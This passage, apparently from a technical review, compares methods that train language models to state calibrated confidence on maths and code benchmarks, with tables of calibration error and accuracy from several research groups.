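| AIME 2024, DCPO | 0.188 | 0.279 | 0.085 |
| AIME 2025, correctness reward only | 0.593 | 0.396 | 0.490 |
| AIME 2025, RLCR | 0.134 | 0.345 | 0.231 |
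| AIME 2025, DCPO | 0.130 | 0.388 | 0.143 |

RLCR is the fairest test because none of the three groups invented it. It produces a lower ECE than ordinary training on the two AIME exams that all three groups used, and on AIME 2026 for the two groups that included it. The reduction on AIME 2025 ranges from 0.05 to 0.46, but the direction is consistent enough to conclude that rewarding accurate confidence reduces overconfidence on the AIME.

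These results don't show whether DCPO is better than RLCR. On AIME 2025, the two are equal in Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR is slightly ahead in Fan and colleagues', and DCPO is well ahead in the CalibSFT paper. DCPO's good result in the CalibSFT paper shows that it can work outside the laboratory that developed it. CREDO's large lead comes from one group's experiments, and that group also got an unusually poor result for DCPO.

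### The cost in accuracy

Ma and colleagues' main objection to RLCR is that it makes models worse at mathematics. These are the accuracies with a reward for correctness only and with RLCR:

| Test | Ma and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | CalibSFT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% → 90.2% | 93.9% → 93.2% | 89.5% → 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% → 32.8% | 61.0% → 56.4% | 52.9% → 59.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% → 24.1% | 45.1% → 38.2% | 43.4% → 43.3% |

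RLCR lowers the AIME 2024 score by 7 points in one laboratory's tests and raises it by about as much in another's. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of this size could be noise even when two models are tested on the same problems. MATH-500 is a better guide because it has more problems, and the changes on it are small and mostly favour RLCR.

Other comparisons disagree on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, and RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all five tests, by 4.5 points on average. In Fan and colleagues' single runs, RLCR was 3.5 points less accurate than GRPO with 8 billion parameters, equally accurate with 4 billion and 3.4 points more accurate with 1.7 billion. Training for calibration may lower accuracy by a few points in some set-ups, but the loss is avoidable, since DCPO and CREDO were both at least as accurate as GRPO on average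 in Fan and colleagues' tests.

### From code to mathematics

If training only taught a model which competition problems it tends to get wrong, the benefit should disappear when the training problems are of another kind. Fan and colleagues tested this by training on programming problems and then measuring confidence on mathematics:

| Method | Average accuracy, trained on code | Average ECE, trained on code | AIME 2025 ECE, trained on code | AIME 2025 ECE, trained on mathematics |
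|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.4% | 0.335 | 0.587 | 0.396 |
| RLCR | 51.5% | 0.170 | 0.306 | 0.345 |
| DCPO | 54.8% | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.388 |
| CREDO | 56.0% | 0.117 | 0.146 | 0.129 |

The improvement in calibration transfers from code to mathematics. Models trained on code with RLCR or DCPO even had a lower ECE on AIME 2025 than those trained on mathematics, although they solved far fewer of the problems. Much of what they learned must therefore be a general tendency to state low confidence. This fits the view that overconfidence is partly a tendency to write high numbers.

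DCPO's result is less impressive than it looks. After the model was trained on code, its ECE and Brier score differed by at most 0.004 on each of the seven mathematics sets. The two scores match when a model states only 0 or 1, because each misjudged answer then adds exactly 1 to both sums. The model had probably learned to give a verdict of right or wrong instead of a probability, and DCPO's absolute difference pushes it in that direction.

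Transfer is weaker in the other direction, from mathematics to other tasks. After training on mathematics, average ECE on code was 0.315 for GRPO, 0.330 for DCPO, 0.228 for RLCR and 0.138 for CREDO. The CalibSFT paper found that a model trained with RLCR on mathematics was overconfident by 52 points on NQOpen, a set of factual questions. Adding CalibSFT lowered the model's ECE on NQOpen from 0.524 to 0.309, which is still a large error.

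### Larger models

Qwen3-14B is the largest model in any of these experiments. Ma and colleagues found that its average ECE was 0.135 after DCPO, compared with 0.217 after GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. But the strongest commercial models may behave differently, and outside researchers can't retrain them or add tokens to their vocabularies.

The AIME is also too easy to test calibration in such models, and the harder AMO-Bench has only 50 problems, which is too few to detect small improvements.
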